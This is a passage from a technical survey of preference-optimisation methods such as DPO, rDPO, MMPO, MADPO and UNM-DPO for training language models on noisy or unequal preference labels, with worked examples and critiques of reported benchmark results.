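No finite margin satisfies a target of 1.25, because a probability can't exceed 1. The average rDPO push on an easy pair is 1.25 − p, which never falls below 0.25, so the margin keeps growing. On hard pairs the margin stops at 1.1, although the annotators' real preference is just as strong. The rDPO targets average to the correct value of 1, but they are too high for easy pairs and too low for hard ones.

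Like rDPO, the mixture likelihood raises the easy pairs' margins without limit and stops at 1.1 on the hard ones. But its push fades as the margin grows. At a margin of 5, the average push on an easy pair is 0.004, compared with 0.26 for rDPO.

All four methods would order easy and hard pairs correctly if they could fit each pair separately. When pairs share parameters, a gradient that never vanishes on easy pairs can make the model fit hard pairs worse. In DPO, this gradient also keeps moving the model away from the reference.

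Economists have studied a related problem in models of yes-or-no choices. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* cites a 1998 result by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton that, when errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables, estimated effects differ from the true ones in proportion to the sum of the two misclassification probabilities. If both probabilities equal ε, this corresponds to the factor 1 − 2ε. When errors depend on the explanatory variables, a single factor no longer describes the bias, just as a single ε cannot correct both groups here.

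### How much damage uniform flips do without a correction

A uniform correction matters less if ordinary training already tolerates the flips. Im and Li analysed uncorrected DPO, IPO and SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss) after a limited number of training steps. They assume that prompts form two clusters that call for opposite answers. If the clusters are compact and well separated, the share of new pairs that the trained model misorders stays close to zero until the flip rate ε is near one half. With less distinct clusters, the number of pairs needed for a given robustness grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is roughly how it grows for rDPO with a known ε.

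They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or do not express a given attitude, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy remained stable up to higher flip rates for an attitude whose two sets of statements lay far apart in the model's internal representation than for one with less separation.

Other evidence suggests more harm. *ROPO* (2024) cites a finding that a 10% increase in the noise rate can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. This need not contradict Im and Li's result, because they measured whether a model orders pairs correctly, while a win rate depends on the text the model generates. The statements in their data also fall into two clear groups, and pairs of long chat responses may not.

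Im and Li remark that their result would also apply when flip probabilities vary, with the average rate in place of ε, because the proof only limits the number of flips. This seems too optimistic when flips are concentrated in one part of the data. For example, two equally large, compact clusters might have central directions 60° apart, with 45% flips in one and none in the other. If every pair had the average flip rate of 22.5%, the first step of training would order both clusters correctly. With the flips concentrated in one cluster, the first step orders that cluster wrongly, even though most of its labels are right. Longer training could correct the mistake, but their guarantee covers early training.

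### Choosing ε when nobody knows it

Training libraries let the developer choose ε. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes one setting, between 0 and 0.5, that serves as ε for both cDPO and rDPO. PyTorch has a similar setting for its DPO loss. Both default to 0, so a developer who doesn't change them trains as if there were no flips.

One option is to take the flip rate ε from published estimates, but *ROPO* reports that these range from 20% to 40% across studies of human and machine labels. Over that range, the constant term that rDPO adds to DPO's gradient weight rises from 0.33 to 2.

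Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on HH-RLHF and chose the one that gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. The held-out labels are noisy too, but uniform flips, unlike predictable mistakes, do not change which model scores best on average. A true flip rate of ε multiplies each model's distance from 50% accuracy by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 25%, models with true accuracies of 80% and 76% would score 65% and 63%, so telling them apart takes more held-out pairs.

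The best value of ε was 0.1, well below the 25% or more that Im and Li cite for the same dataset. Perhaps much of the disagreement on HH-RLHF does not come from flipped labels. The tuned ε may also reflect something other than the flip rate, because raising it in rDPO strengthens every update, much as a larger learning rate would. The researchers then used the same value for cDPO without tuning it separately, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage in their comparison on this dataset.

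Statisticians often estimate the error rate together with the model. For instance, a package on R-universe fits logistic regressions with either separate rates for false positives and false negatives or one rate for both. ε can be estimated from the data because the share of wrong labels never falls below it, even on very unequal pairs. However, *Logistic regression in the presence of error-prone labels* points out that reversing every preference and replacing each error rate with one minus that rate fits the data equally well, so the rate has to stay below one half.

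Joint estimation is riskier when a large language model is trained on one label per pair. If the model can memorise the labels, it can give each one a probability close to 1. The mixture likelihood is then about 1 − ε for every pair, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of ε is 0, however many labels were flipped.

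## Margins and soft targets set by the size of the preference

Many preference datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, indicate which response is preferred and how much better it is. Several methods use the size of the preference to treat clear and close pairs differently, without estimating a flip probability for each pair. These methods make different assumptions about annotators, and some do not model noise at all.

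### Target margins, soft targets and temperatures

Let m be the model margin and s the recorded size of the preference, such as a difference of 3 points between two scores. One option is to subtract a target margin t, which grows with s:

−log σ(m − t)

Meta trained the reward model for its Llama 2 chat models this way. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) explains that Meta mapped annotators' ratings to a four-point scale and subtracted a fixed margin for each rating from the difference between the two rewards. This made the reward model more accurate on helpfulness. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) applied the idea to DPO. Their method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), uses the same loss, with DPO's model margin as m and an offset that reflects how much better the preferred response is.

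Kim and colleagues' own method, MMPO, sets a soft target instead. It converts the score difference into a probability q = σ(ks), where k is a tuned constant, and trains the model towards that probability:

−q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m)

cDPO has the same form, but with one q for every pair.

A third option is a separate temperature for each pair, which divides the margin by a noise scale ω:

−log σ(m/ω)

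In DPO this means replacing β with β/ω for that pair.

A soft target of 0.7 implies that if annotators judged the pair many times, 30% of the labels would favour the other response. Those labels need not be flips, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same 30% at a reward gap of 0.85. A noise scale above 1 implies that choices are more random than the Bradley–Terry model predicts at a given gap. Some methods learn this scale from the data instead of deriving it from a rating.

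A target margin t sets a minimum gap between the two responses' scores and does not imply an error rate. If the label had favoured the other response just as strongly, the loss would have required the same gap in the opposite direction. The loss therefore gives the two possible labels probabilities of σ(m − t) and σ(−m − t), where m is the actual score gap, and these add up to less than 1. When m is 0 and t is 0.85, each is about 0.3. One could treat the missing 40% as the chance of a tie, but then a stronger recorded preference would make a tie more likely.

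### One pair under each loss

Suppose GPT-4 gives two responses scores of 8 and 5, and the constant k turns the 3-point difference into a soft target of 0.7. The matching reward gap is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The table shows the model margin that minimises each loss in two cases. In the first, every label favours the higher-scoring response. In the second, annotators label the pair many times, 70% of the labels favour that response, and every label records the same preference strength.

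| Loss | Every label favours the higher-scoring response | 70% of labels favour it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | 0.85 |
| Target margin of 0.85 | No limit | 1.32 |
| Soft target of 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Noise scale of 2 | No limit | 1.69 |

When a pair has one label, only the soft-target loss has its minimum at a finite margin. The other losses differ only in their gradient weight, which at a margin of 0 is 0.5 for DPO, 0.7 with the target margin and 0.25 with the noise scale.

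When labels already vary, the soft target smooths them again, as cDPO does. If 70% of labels favour one response and the soft target is 0.7, the average target falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, so the model underestimates the gap. This happens in datasets with one human choice per pair and a separate strength rating, but not in UltraFeedback, where the labels come from the same scores as the soft targets and always favour the higher-scoring response. The target margin instead overestimates the gap. The noise scale doubles the gap, which is correct only if annotators are twice as random on this pair as the plain model assumes.

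### When a model estimates the strength

Human ratings are expensive. *LRHP* (2024) points out that Llama 2's approach needs many annotators and proposes predicting the margins from a small hand-labelled sample. Other methods use the margins of the model being trained or the scores of a separate reward model.

γ-PO, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, gives each pair i its own target margin:

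−log σ(mᵢ − tᵢ)

For each batch, the method chooses values of tᵢ that make this loss small, while keeping their average at a preset value and penalizing differences between them. Lowering tᵢ reduces the loss most on pairs with a small or negative model margin, so the method lowers the target margins for those pairs and raises them for pairs with a larger model margin.

The γ-PO paper interprets its lower targets on close pairs as stronger label smoothing, but its formula gives the opposite result whenever the model agrees with the label. For a pair with a model margin of 1, lowering the target from 0.5 to 0.4 corresponds to a smoothing rate of about −0.03, which sharpens the label. γ-PO also does not protect against labels that the model strongly contradicts, because the gradient weight, σ(tᵢ − mᵢ), approaches 1 as the model margin mᵢ becomes more negative, as in DPO.

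β-DPO (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) changes the temperature instead. As Rho (2025) describes it in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, the method sets one β for each training batch:

β_batch = β[1 + a(h̄ − h₀)]

Here h is the model margin before it is multiplied by β, h̄ is its average over the batch, h₀ is a threshold and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The loss is −log σ(β_batch × h). A batch with large margins gets a higher β, which implies a smaller noise scale. β-DPO also samples pairs with margins near h₀ more often, so it tends to drop both very clear pairs and pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order to the label.

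Rho objects that close and clear pairs in the same batch share one β, which can become negative. With a base β of 0.1, a = 0.6 and h₀ = 0, an average h of −2 gives a β of −0.02. The loss then pushes the model away from the recorded preferences.

MADPO, Rho's alternative, first trains a reward model on the same pairs. If g is the reward model's gap in favour of the recorded label, the DPO loss for that pair gets a weight w:

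−w log σ(m), where w = σ(cg)/σ(g) if g > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise

The coefficient c depends on the size of the gap:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / {1 + [(c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)] exp(λ(|g| − τ))}

It is above 1 for gaps smaller than the threshold τ and below 1 for larger ones, and λ controls how sharply it changes. Rho proves that if the reward model is exact and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy learns a gap of c × g on close pairs, which corresponds to a noise scale of c.

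For the pair with a true gap of 0.85 and c = 2, a label for the better response gets a weight of 1.21 and a label for the worse one gets 0.52. The better response then receives 84% of the total label weight instead of 70%, so the learned gap doubles to 1.69.

MADPO can give a label more weight when the reward model contradicts it more strongly. With τ = 4, λ = 1, c_max = 2 and c_min = 0.5, the weight is 0.28 when the reward model scores the rejected response 2 above the preferred one, but 1, the same as in DPO, when the gap is 4 or more. Rho fixes the weight at 1 for these labels because the formula would otherwise make it enormous, and acknowledges that they may be mislabelled.

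### How the methods performed

Kim and colleagues tested MMPO without injected flips by training Gemma models on UltraFeedback and on SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers scored by user votes. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 6.84 before preference training.

| Training method | UltraFeedback | SHP |
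|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| DPO on pairs whose scores differ by more than 2 | 7.07 | 7.04 |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

In a direct comparison on UltraFeedback, soft targets that vary with the pair did better than cDPO's uniform target, which scored 7.12 with smoothing rates of both 0.1 and 0.2. But the 0.13-point gain over DPO is hard to trust. Removing only the 6% of pairs with equal scores lowered DPO's result by 0.47 points, although GPT-4's scores give no reason to prefer either response in those pairs. Removing more pairs then raised the result slightly. Differences of this size may come from chance variation between training runs.

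The 0.74-point gain on SHP is more persuasive, because ordinary DPO left the model worse than before training. The UltraFeedback model also became better calibrated. On a collection of human preference datasets, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10.

For γ-PO, the researchers had each base model generate five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed the training pair. Their main tests used SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, needs no reference model and has a fixed target margin. The table averages one win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and two on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts. One of the AlpacaEval rates is length-controlled, meaning it adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

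| Base model and injected flips | SimPO | With label smoothing | With β-DPO | With γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 44.1 | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 26.9 | 27.1 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 63.6 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 40.2 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 10% | 24.9 | 25.9 | 25.5 | 26.3 |
| Mistral 7B, 20% | 23.1 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 24.7 |

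Sun, Wu and colleagues call the smoothing baseline rDPO, but the loss they give for it has cDPO's form, so these results do not show whether γ-PO beats the unbiased correction. They report trying smoothing rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, all well below the 20% flip rate in the harder test.

γ-PO led smoothing on Mistral by 1.9 points without injected flips but by only 0.4 and 0.6 points with them, although the researchers conclude that it handles flipped labels better. Both of the smaller leads are below the standard error of a single AlpacaEval win rate, which is about 1.4 points. The flips were also uniform, so the test does not measure how well γ-PO handles errors that depend on the pair.

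It is also unclear whether the varying margins caused the gain on Mistral. The target margins plotted for this model all lie between about 0.23 and 0.28. A difference of 0.05 can change a pair's gradient weight by at most about 5%. The range is much wider for Qwen, from roughly 1.5 to 5, so the explanation is more plausible there.

Rho tested MADPO on film reviews using a model with 270 million parameters. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, from −3 to 3, and simulated annotators chose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with no injected flips. In the "high quality" dataset, the model wrote both responses in each pair. In the "low quality" dataset, each pair combined a high-scoring response from the model with a real negative review. "Low quality" therefore refers to how obvious the preferences were, not to a higher rate of wrong labels. MADPO's mean reward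 was 2.23 on the high-quality data and 1.95 on the low-quality data. DPO scored 1.62 and 1.48, and β-DPO scored 1.67 and 1.76.

However, Rho tuned MADPO and β-DPO separately on each dataset and left DPO at β = 0.1. Some of MADPO's settings also barely distinguish close pairs from clear ones. True gaps in this experiment cannot exceed 6, so with a threshold of 7 the method amplifies every pair unless the reward model overestimates its gap. At the highest amplification Rho tried, c falls from about 4 at a tie to 1.8 at a gap of 6. Larger thresholds and stronger amplification generally helped, although a threshold of 4 worked best on the high-quality data. The experiment needs a control that runs DPO with a smaller β for all pairs, because that might have achieved much of the same gain.

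### Do close pairs help or hurt?

MADPO increases the influence of close pairs, whereas MMPO and γ-PO reduce it. Other researchers discard these pairs as noise. *When Labelers Stay Silent* argues that forcing annotators to choose between responses they can't distinguish adds noise, and proposes recording and modelling ties instead.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that the trouble with small-margin pairs comes partly from the loss. DPO rewards a larger difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, and training can increase that difference while making both responses less likely. This effect, called likelihood displacement, can happen even when every label is correct, and earlier work links it to pairs of similar responses.

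The researchers divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score difference and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results worsened steadily from the group with the largest differences to the group with the smallest. Kim and colleagues found that removing close pairs from UltraFeedback made DPO worse. Both findings can hold, because a model can learn less from a close pair than from a clear one and still benefit from it.

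Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, in order from largest to smallest score difference. It then runs supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with score differences below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset, training the model to imitate the preferred response and ignoring the rejected one.

| Llama 3 8B | DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 9.4% | 14.4% |
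| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 16.8% | 36.7% |
| Arena-Hard, two reported win rates | 20.4% and 31.2% | 16.6% and 26.3% |
| MT-bench score | 5.94 | 6.17 |

With this model, MixDPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, although the researchers say it consistently outperforms the alternatives. With Mistral, it matched or beat DPO on every measure. They also compared three ways to finish after an identical first stage: continuing with DPO on the close pairs, stopping, or switching to imitation. Imitation gave a notably better length-controlled win rate than stopping, while the raw win rate changed little. But the benefit depended on using imitation for few pairs. When they raised the threshold to 1.5, so that about half the dataset went to imitation, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, well below DPO's.

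These results support keeping close pairs, but they are weak evidence about whether the labels on those pairs are right. Imitating the worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm, so imitation may work because it hardly depends on the label. A more direct test would be to train on the rejected responses from the same close pairs and see whether the gain disappears.

Another of their experiments shows why benchmark gains alone can't settle the matter. They ran DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score, so the choice of winner was arbitrary by that measure. Mistral's length-controlled win rate still rose from 2.4% to 4.2%, while Llama's fell from 3.7% to 2.7%.

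### When the strength signal is wrong

Even honest ratings of preference strength are not measured in units of the reward gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a default that converts successive strength levels into equally spaced margins, scaled by one coefficient, but annotators may not space their preferences equally. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) treats margins from ratings as noisy and instead uses judgments of which of two preferences is stronger. It also cites a finding that multiplying the loss by the recorded margin works better than subtracting the margin from the reward gap, as Llama 2 does. Multiplying has the same effect as repeating clear pairs more often, so rating errors affect training differently than they do with subtraction.

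Text similarity is no safer than ratings for estimating the size of a preference. Kim and colleagues found that UltraFeedback responses with larger score differences tended to be less similar, but Pang and colleagues, who measured similarity with a different program, found that they tended to be more similar.

Pang and colleagues also tested MixDPO with deliberately misplaced pairs. They swapped the closest tenth of the dataset with the next-closest tenth, so that DPO received the closest pairs and imitation received somewhat clearer ones. The length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%, although the raw win rate, at 30.3%, stayed well above DPO's. The researchers describe this result as comparable to the baselines, but a modest error in ranking the pairs removed the whole length-controlled gain.

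For MADPO, Rho proves a bound on how much errors in the reward model can change the loss. The bound assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it does not cover a reward model that has learned from systematically wrong labels. It is also very loose. One of its factors is about 163,000 for rewards between −3 and 3, and part of the bound does not shrink as more data is collected.

MMPO is most vulnerable when the same mistake determines both the label and its strength. The score difference is never negative, so the soft target is always at least 0.5, and the method cannot treat a label as more likely wrong than right. Suppose GPT-4 overrates a long but worse answer and scores it 9 points higher than the better one. With the constant k from the earlier example, the soft target is 0.93, and training pushes the margin to 2.5 in favor of the worse answer. With cDPO and a uniform flip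 rate of 20%, the margin would stop at 1.39.

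## Noise scales that vary with the prompt or the response

Annotators may choose more randomly on some prompts than on others, even when the reward gaps are equal. For example, a vague request leaves each annotator to guess what the user wanted. A noise scale that varies between prompts can represent this, but preference labels alone cannot determine the scale. To determine it, one method published in 2026 adds recorded preference strengths, and another from the same year adds quality labels for individual responses.

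### Randomness that belongs to a prompt or a response

The heteroscedastic Bradley–Terry model ("heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise varies) builds on the random impressions behind the plain model. An annotator's impression of a response is still its true quality plus a Gumbel error, but the model now multiplies the error by ω(x), a positive noise scale for the prompt x. The choice probability becomes

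P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] / ω(x))

With a reward gap of 2, annotators choose the better response 98% of the time at a noise scale of 0.5, 88% at 1, 73% at 2, 62% at 4 and 55% at 10. The probability approaches 50% as the scale grows but never falls below it, because dividing the gap by a positive number cannot change its sign. The model therefore cannot represent systematic reversal, as in the earlier example where a bonus for length led annotators to choose the worse response 62% of the time. It could match that figure only by giving the worse response the higher reward.

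A large noise scale also has a different effect from a high flip probability. At a reward gap of 2, a scale of 2 and a flip probability of 0.197 both give a 73% chance that the annotator chooses the higher-reward response. For another pair with the same prompt and a gap of 8, that chance rises to 98% with the noise scale but only 80% with the flip probability. A noise scale therefore suits prompts where annotators hesitate over close calls but still recognise a clear winner. It is a poor model of careless clicking, which causes errors at any gap.

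Thurstone's normal errors allow a finer version, in which each response has its own amount of noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, treat the impression that a response makes as normally distributed with mean r and standard deviation s, and train a reward model to predict both. The choice probability is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

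where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the first response wins 92% of the time. Raising the second response's standard deviation to 2 lowers this to 69%. A joke that delights some readers and annoys others might have such a wide spread, and it would make every comparison involving it less predictable. Here too, the response with the higher mean always wins at least half the time.

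This model is meant to describe divided tastes rather than to correct mistakes. Fang and colleagues object that a Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by moving the two rewards closer together, so it treats a controversial response like a mediocre one.

### Why preferences alone cannot determine the scale

Choice probabilities depend only on the reward gap divided by the noise scale. A gap of 1 with a scale of 1 and a gap of 2 with a scale of 2 both give a 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward response. Multiplying a prompt's noise scale and all its rewards by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so even unlimited labels could not determine the right number.

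Suppose the noise scale depends only on the prompt. If we divide each reward by its prompt's scale, a plain Bradley–Terry model with the new rewards predicts exactly the same choices. A sufficiently flexible reward model therefore fits preferences no better with a prompt-level scale than without one.

Although the scale is unidentified, it still affects how strongly DPO changes the model. Doubling the scale doubles the model's best margin for a pair whose labels vary, and halves the initial effect of each label.

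The normal model has the same problem. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number doesn't change the preference probabilities, and neither does adding a constant to all the means. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the multiplier and the constant could differ from prompt to prompt.

An earlier method, from Hong, Li and colleagues' *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), learned a scale for every pair but did not treat it as annotator noise. It gave ambiguous pairs small scales and clear pairs large ones, whereas a noise scale would do the opposite. Its DPO variant divides the margin m by the scale ω and multiplies the loss by ω, so the gradient weight is σ(−m/ω). At a margin of 1, the weight is 0.12 for a scale of 0.5 and 0.38 for a scale of 2. The gradient weight therefore shrinks faster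 on ambiguous pairs as the margin grows, which keeps their rewards close together. In one dialogue experiment, the method won 56.0% of comparisons with the starting model, while DPO won 53.4%.

### Preference strengths as a measuring rod

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* introduces UNM-DPO, which combines a prompt scale with target margins based on recorded preference strength. Suppose that each comparison has a known target margin t, measured in the same units as the reward gap d, and that its score is

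(d − t) / ω(x)

Doubling both the reward gap and the scale now changes the score, because the target margin t stays fixed. For one prompt, the scores have been proved to determine the scale and all the compared reward gaps if and only if there is no way to assign a number to each response so that the differences between those numbers reproduce every target margin.

Response A leads response B by 2, and B leads response C by 2, so A leads C by 4. The true noise scale is 2.

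Suppose the target margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces these margins, so the condition fails. The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 with a scale of 1 also produce them.

If all three target margins are 1, no such numbers exist, because the two steps from A to C would add up to 2 rather than 1. The scores are now 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Adding the scores for the two steps and subtracting the score for A over C cancels the unknown gaps and leaves −1/ω. This equals −0.5, so ω is 2. Two comparisons of the same pair with different target margins would also determine the scale, because subtracting one score from the other cancels the gap.

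The proof treats the scores as given. Real labels supply only a winner and a strength rating, and a single pair of responses with one rating can never meet the condition. The researchers checked their training data and found that the condition held for none of the 6,765 prompts from HelpSteer2 and for 12 of the 22,756 from HelpSteer3. The theorem therefore shows what kind of data would identify a separate scale for each prompt, but it does not justify the scales that UNM-DPO learns.

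### How UNM-DPO fits and uses its scale

With so little information about any one prompt, UNM-DPO pools the data and learns a function that predicts the scale from features of the prompt. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups. The pilots use DPO with a target margin of 1, 2 or 3, depending on the recorded strength, and a constant scale of 1.
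2. Compute each pair's model margin with the pilot that did not train on its prompt.
3. Train one small network to predict a scale for each prompt from a compressed embedding of its text and, in some versions, its subject domain. The network minimises the average of −log σ((m − t)/ω), where m is the pilot's margin. The researchers keep every scale between 0.5 and 2, fix the geometric mean at 1 and add a small penalty for scales far from 1.
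4. Freeze the network and train the final model with the predicted scales.

A larger scale reduces the loss when a pilot's margin is below the target, and a smaller scale reduces it when the margin is above. For example, with a margin of 0.5 and a target of 2, the loss is 1.70 at a scale of 1 and 1.14 at a scale of 2. The network therefore learns which kinds of prompt leave the pilots' margins below the recorded strength. The researchers do not claim that this shortfall measures annotator noise.

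Training the scale and the final model together went badly, and the scale ended up nearly constant. Most margins were below their targets, so almost every scale rose towards the upper limit, with a mean of 1.99. This version did not fix the mean of the scale. Its model beat a constant-scale version in 52.6% of comparisons, which is within the range of chance.

The final loss can place the target margin in two positions:

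- Outside the division: −log σ(m/ω − t)
- Inside the division: −log σ((m − t)/ω)

With a target of 2 and a scale of 2, the target model margin is 4 in the outside version and 2 in the inside version. The outside version measures recorded strength in multiples of the prompt's noise, so a confident preference on a noisy prompt implies a very large gap. The inside version measures it in reward units, and the scale affects only how sharply the loss changes around the target. On HelpSteer3 with a 1-billion-parameter model, the inside version did slightly better on one set of prompts and the outside version on the other.

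Both versions shrink the gradient on prompts with a high noise scale early in training. At a model margin of 0 and a target of 2, the gradient weight of the inside version is 1.96 at a scale of 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.37 at 2. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the pilots already meet the recorded strengths, regardless of why they fall short on the others.

### How response length can create a false scale

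One possible cause is how DPO computes the margin, which has nothing to do with how annotators judge. DPO sums log-probability ratios over all the tokens in a response, so the same change per token produces a larger margin on longer responses. UNM-DPO proves that this alone can make the fitted scales differ.

Their construction has two prompts with the same target margin and average response length. The two responses in each pair are equally long, and the prompts differ only in how much length varies from pair to pair. The pilots have learned the same preference per token on every pair, and their margin equals the target at the average length.

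For example, let the target margin be 2 and the average length 200 tokens. Responses to the first prompt have either 100 or 300 tokens, with equal probability, so the pilot margins are 1 or 3. Responses to the second have 180 or 220, giving margins of 1.8 or 2.2. A larger scale would lower the average loss for either prompt by shrinking these deviations, but the geometric mean of the scales must stay at 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. Raising the first prompt's scale lowers the loss more because its deviations are larger. With the researchers' penalty, the fitted scales are about 1.95 and 0.51, a nearly fourfold difference between prompts that annotators judged with equal reliability.

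Dividing each response's log-probability ratio by its token count removes the effect. Every pilot margin then equals the target, so every scale fits the data equally well and the penalty sets both scales to 1. The researchers apply this length normalization both when fitting the scale and when training the final model. Their proof assumes pilots that match the target exactly on average, so it shows that false scales can arise but not how common they are in HelpSteer.

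A spread of fitted scales is not evidence that noise varies, because the scales can differ even when there is no difference to explain. In another of the researchers' examples, the pilots exceed the target by 0.55 on both of two prompts. At a common scale of 1, the average loss is 0.456. Setting one scale to 0.5 and the other to 2 lowers the loss, including the penalty, to 0.431, because the gain on one prompt outweighs the loss on the other.

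### What the learned scale adds

A scale can be useful without measuring noise, so the researchers also tested whether a learned scale improved the trained model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3 twice, once with a learned scale and once with a constant scale of 1. Both runs used length normalization and the inside placement, with no injected noise. The Skywork reward model compared each model's responses with those of an ordinary DPO model on 400 and then 800 new prompts.

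| Measure | Constant scale | Learned scale |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over DPO, 400 prompts | 62.0% | 68.0% |
| Win rate over DPO, 800 prompts | 56.6% | 65.3% |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate over GPT-4 Turbo | 17.8% | 21.6% |

The control keeps length normalization and the strength-based margins, and these already beat DPO without a learned scale. Compared directly with the control on the 800 prompts, the learned-scale model won 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The gain also appeared on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so it does not depend on Skywork alone. This is better evidence than most methods of this kind have, because the control changes only the scale.

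The interval covers uncertainty about the prompts but not about training, since each model was trained only once. The learned scale also requires five extra pilot models, and the control gets no equivalent computation.

Without length normalization, a learned scale did not reliably help. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a constant scale beat DPO in 58.1% and 54.8% of comparisons on the two sets of prompts. A learned scale with the inside placement raised these figures by about one point, even though the scale came from pilots of the smaller model, while the outside placement lowered them to 54.5% and 53.3%. With the 1-billion-parameter model, both placements gained five to eight points. Length therefore cannot explain every difference.

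It is also uncertain whether the final model benefits from matching each scale to its prompt. Shuffling the fitted scales among the prompts would preserve their distribution but remove their connection to the text. If the gain remained, the prompt features would not be responsible for it.

### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues identify their normal model with judgements of single responses. For each response, they ask whether its quality exceeds a low threshold a₁ and a high threshold a₂. These two "anchors" amount to sorting responses into bad, middling and good. If the true probabilities of passing the thresholds are p₁ and p₂, the model implies

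p₁ = Φ((r − a₁)/s) and p₂ = Φ((r − a₂)/s)

Writing z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals p₁ and p₂, two equations determine the two unknowns:

s = (a₂ − a₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = a₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its standard deviation is 2 and its mean is 1. If it passed the lower threshold 97.7% of the time instead, its mean would still be 1 but its standard deviation would be 1. Unlike UNM-DPO's condition, this calculation works for any response whose two probabilities are known and needs no loops or repeated comparisons.

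A single yes or no for each threshold does not reveal those probabilities, so the reward model again has to pool similar responses. Its loss is the usual preference loss plus the anchor loss, which has a weight of 0.1 in the main experiments. The researchers prove that the errors in the mean and standard deviation shrink as data accumulate, at a rate that depends on the smaller of the two datasets. In a simulation with known means and standard deviations, the model recovered both well with anchors but not without them.

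In the simulations, the anchors came from the random impressions that the model assumes. Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so for the main experiments the researchers scored every response with Skywork or a DeepSeek language model and set thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each response has one fixed score, so it always falls on the same side of a threshold. A network that could predict the score perfectly would minimise the anchor loss by shrinking the standard deviation towards zero. The fitted standard deviation may therefore partly measure how hard the external score is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

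### What the anchors improved

The main experiments used four datasets in which several judges assessed each pair. The judges were people in three of the datasets and ten reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The preference loss used the share of votes for each response as a soft target. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. "Normal model" means the model with a mean and a standard deviation for each response.

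| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority votes | Normal model, no anchors | With Skywork anchors | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
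| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |

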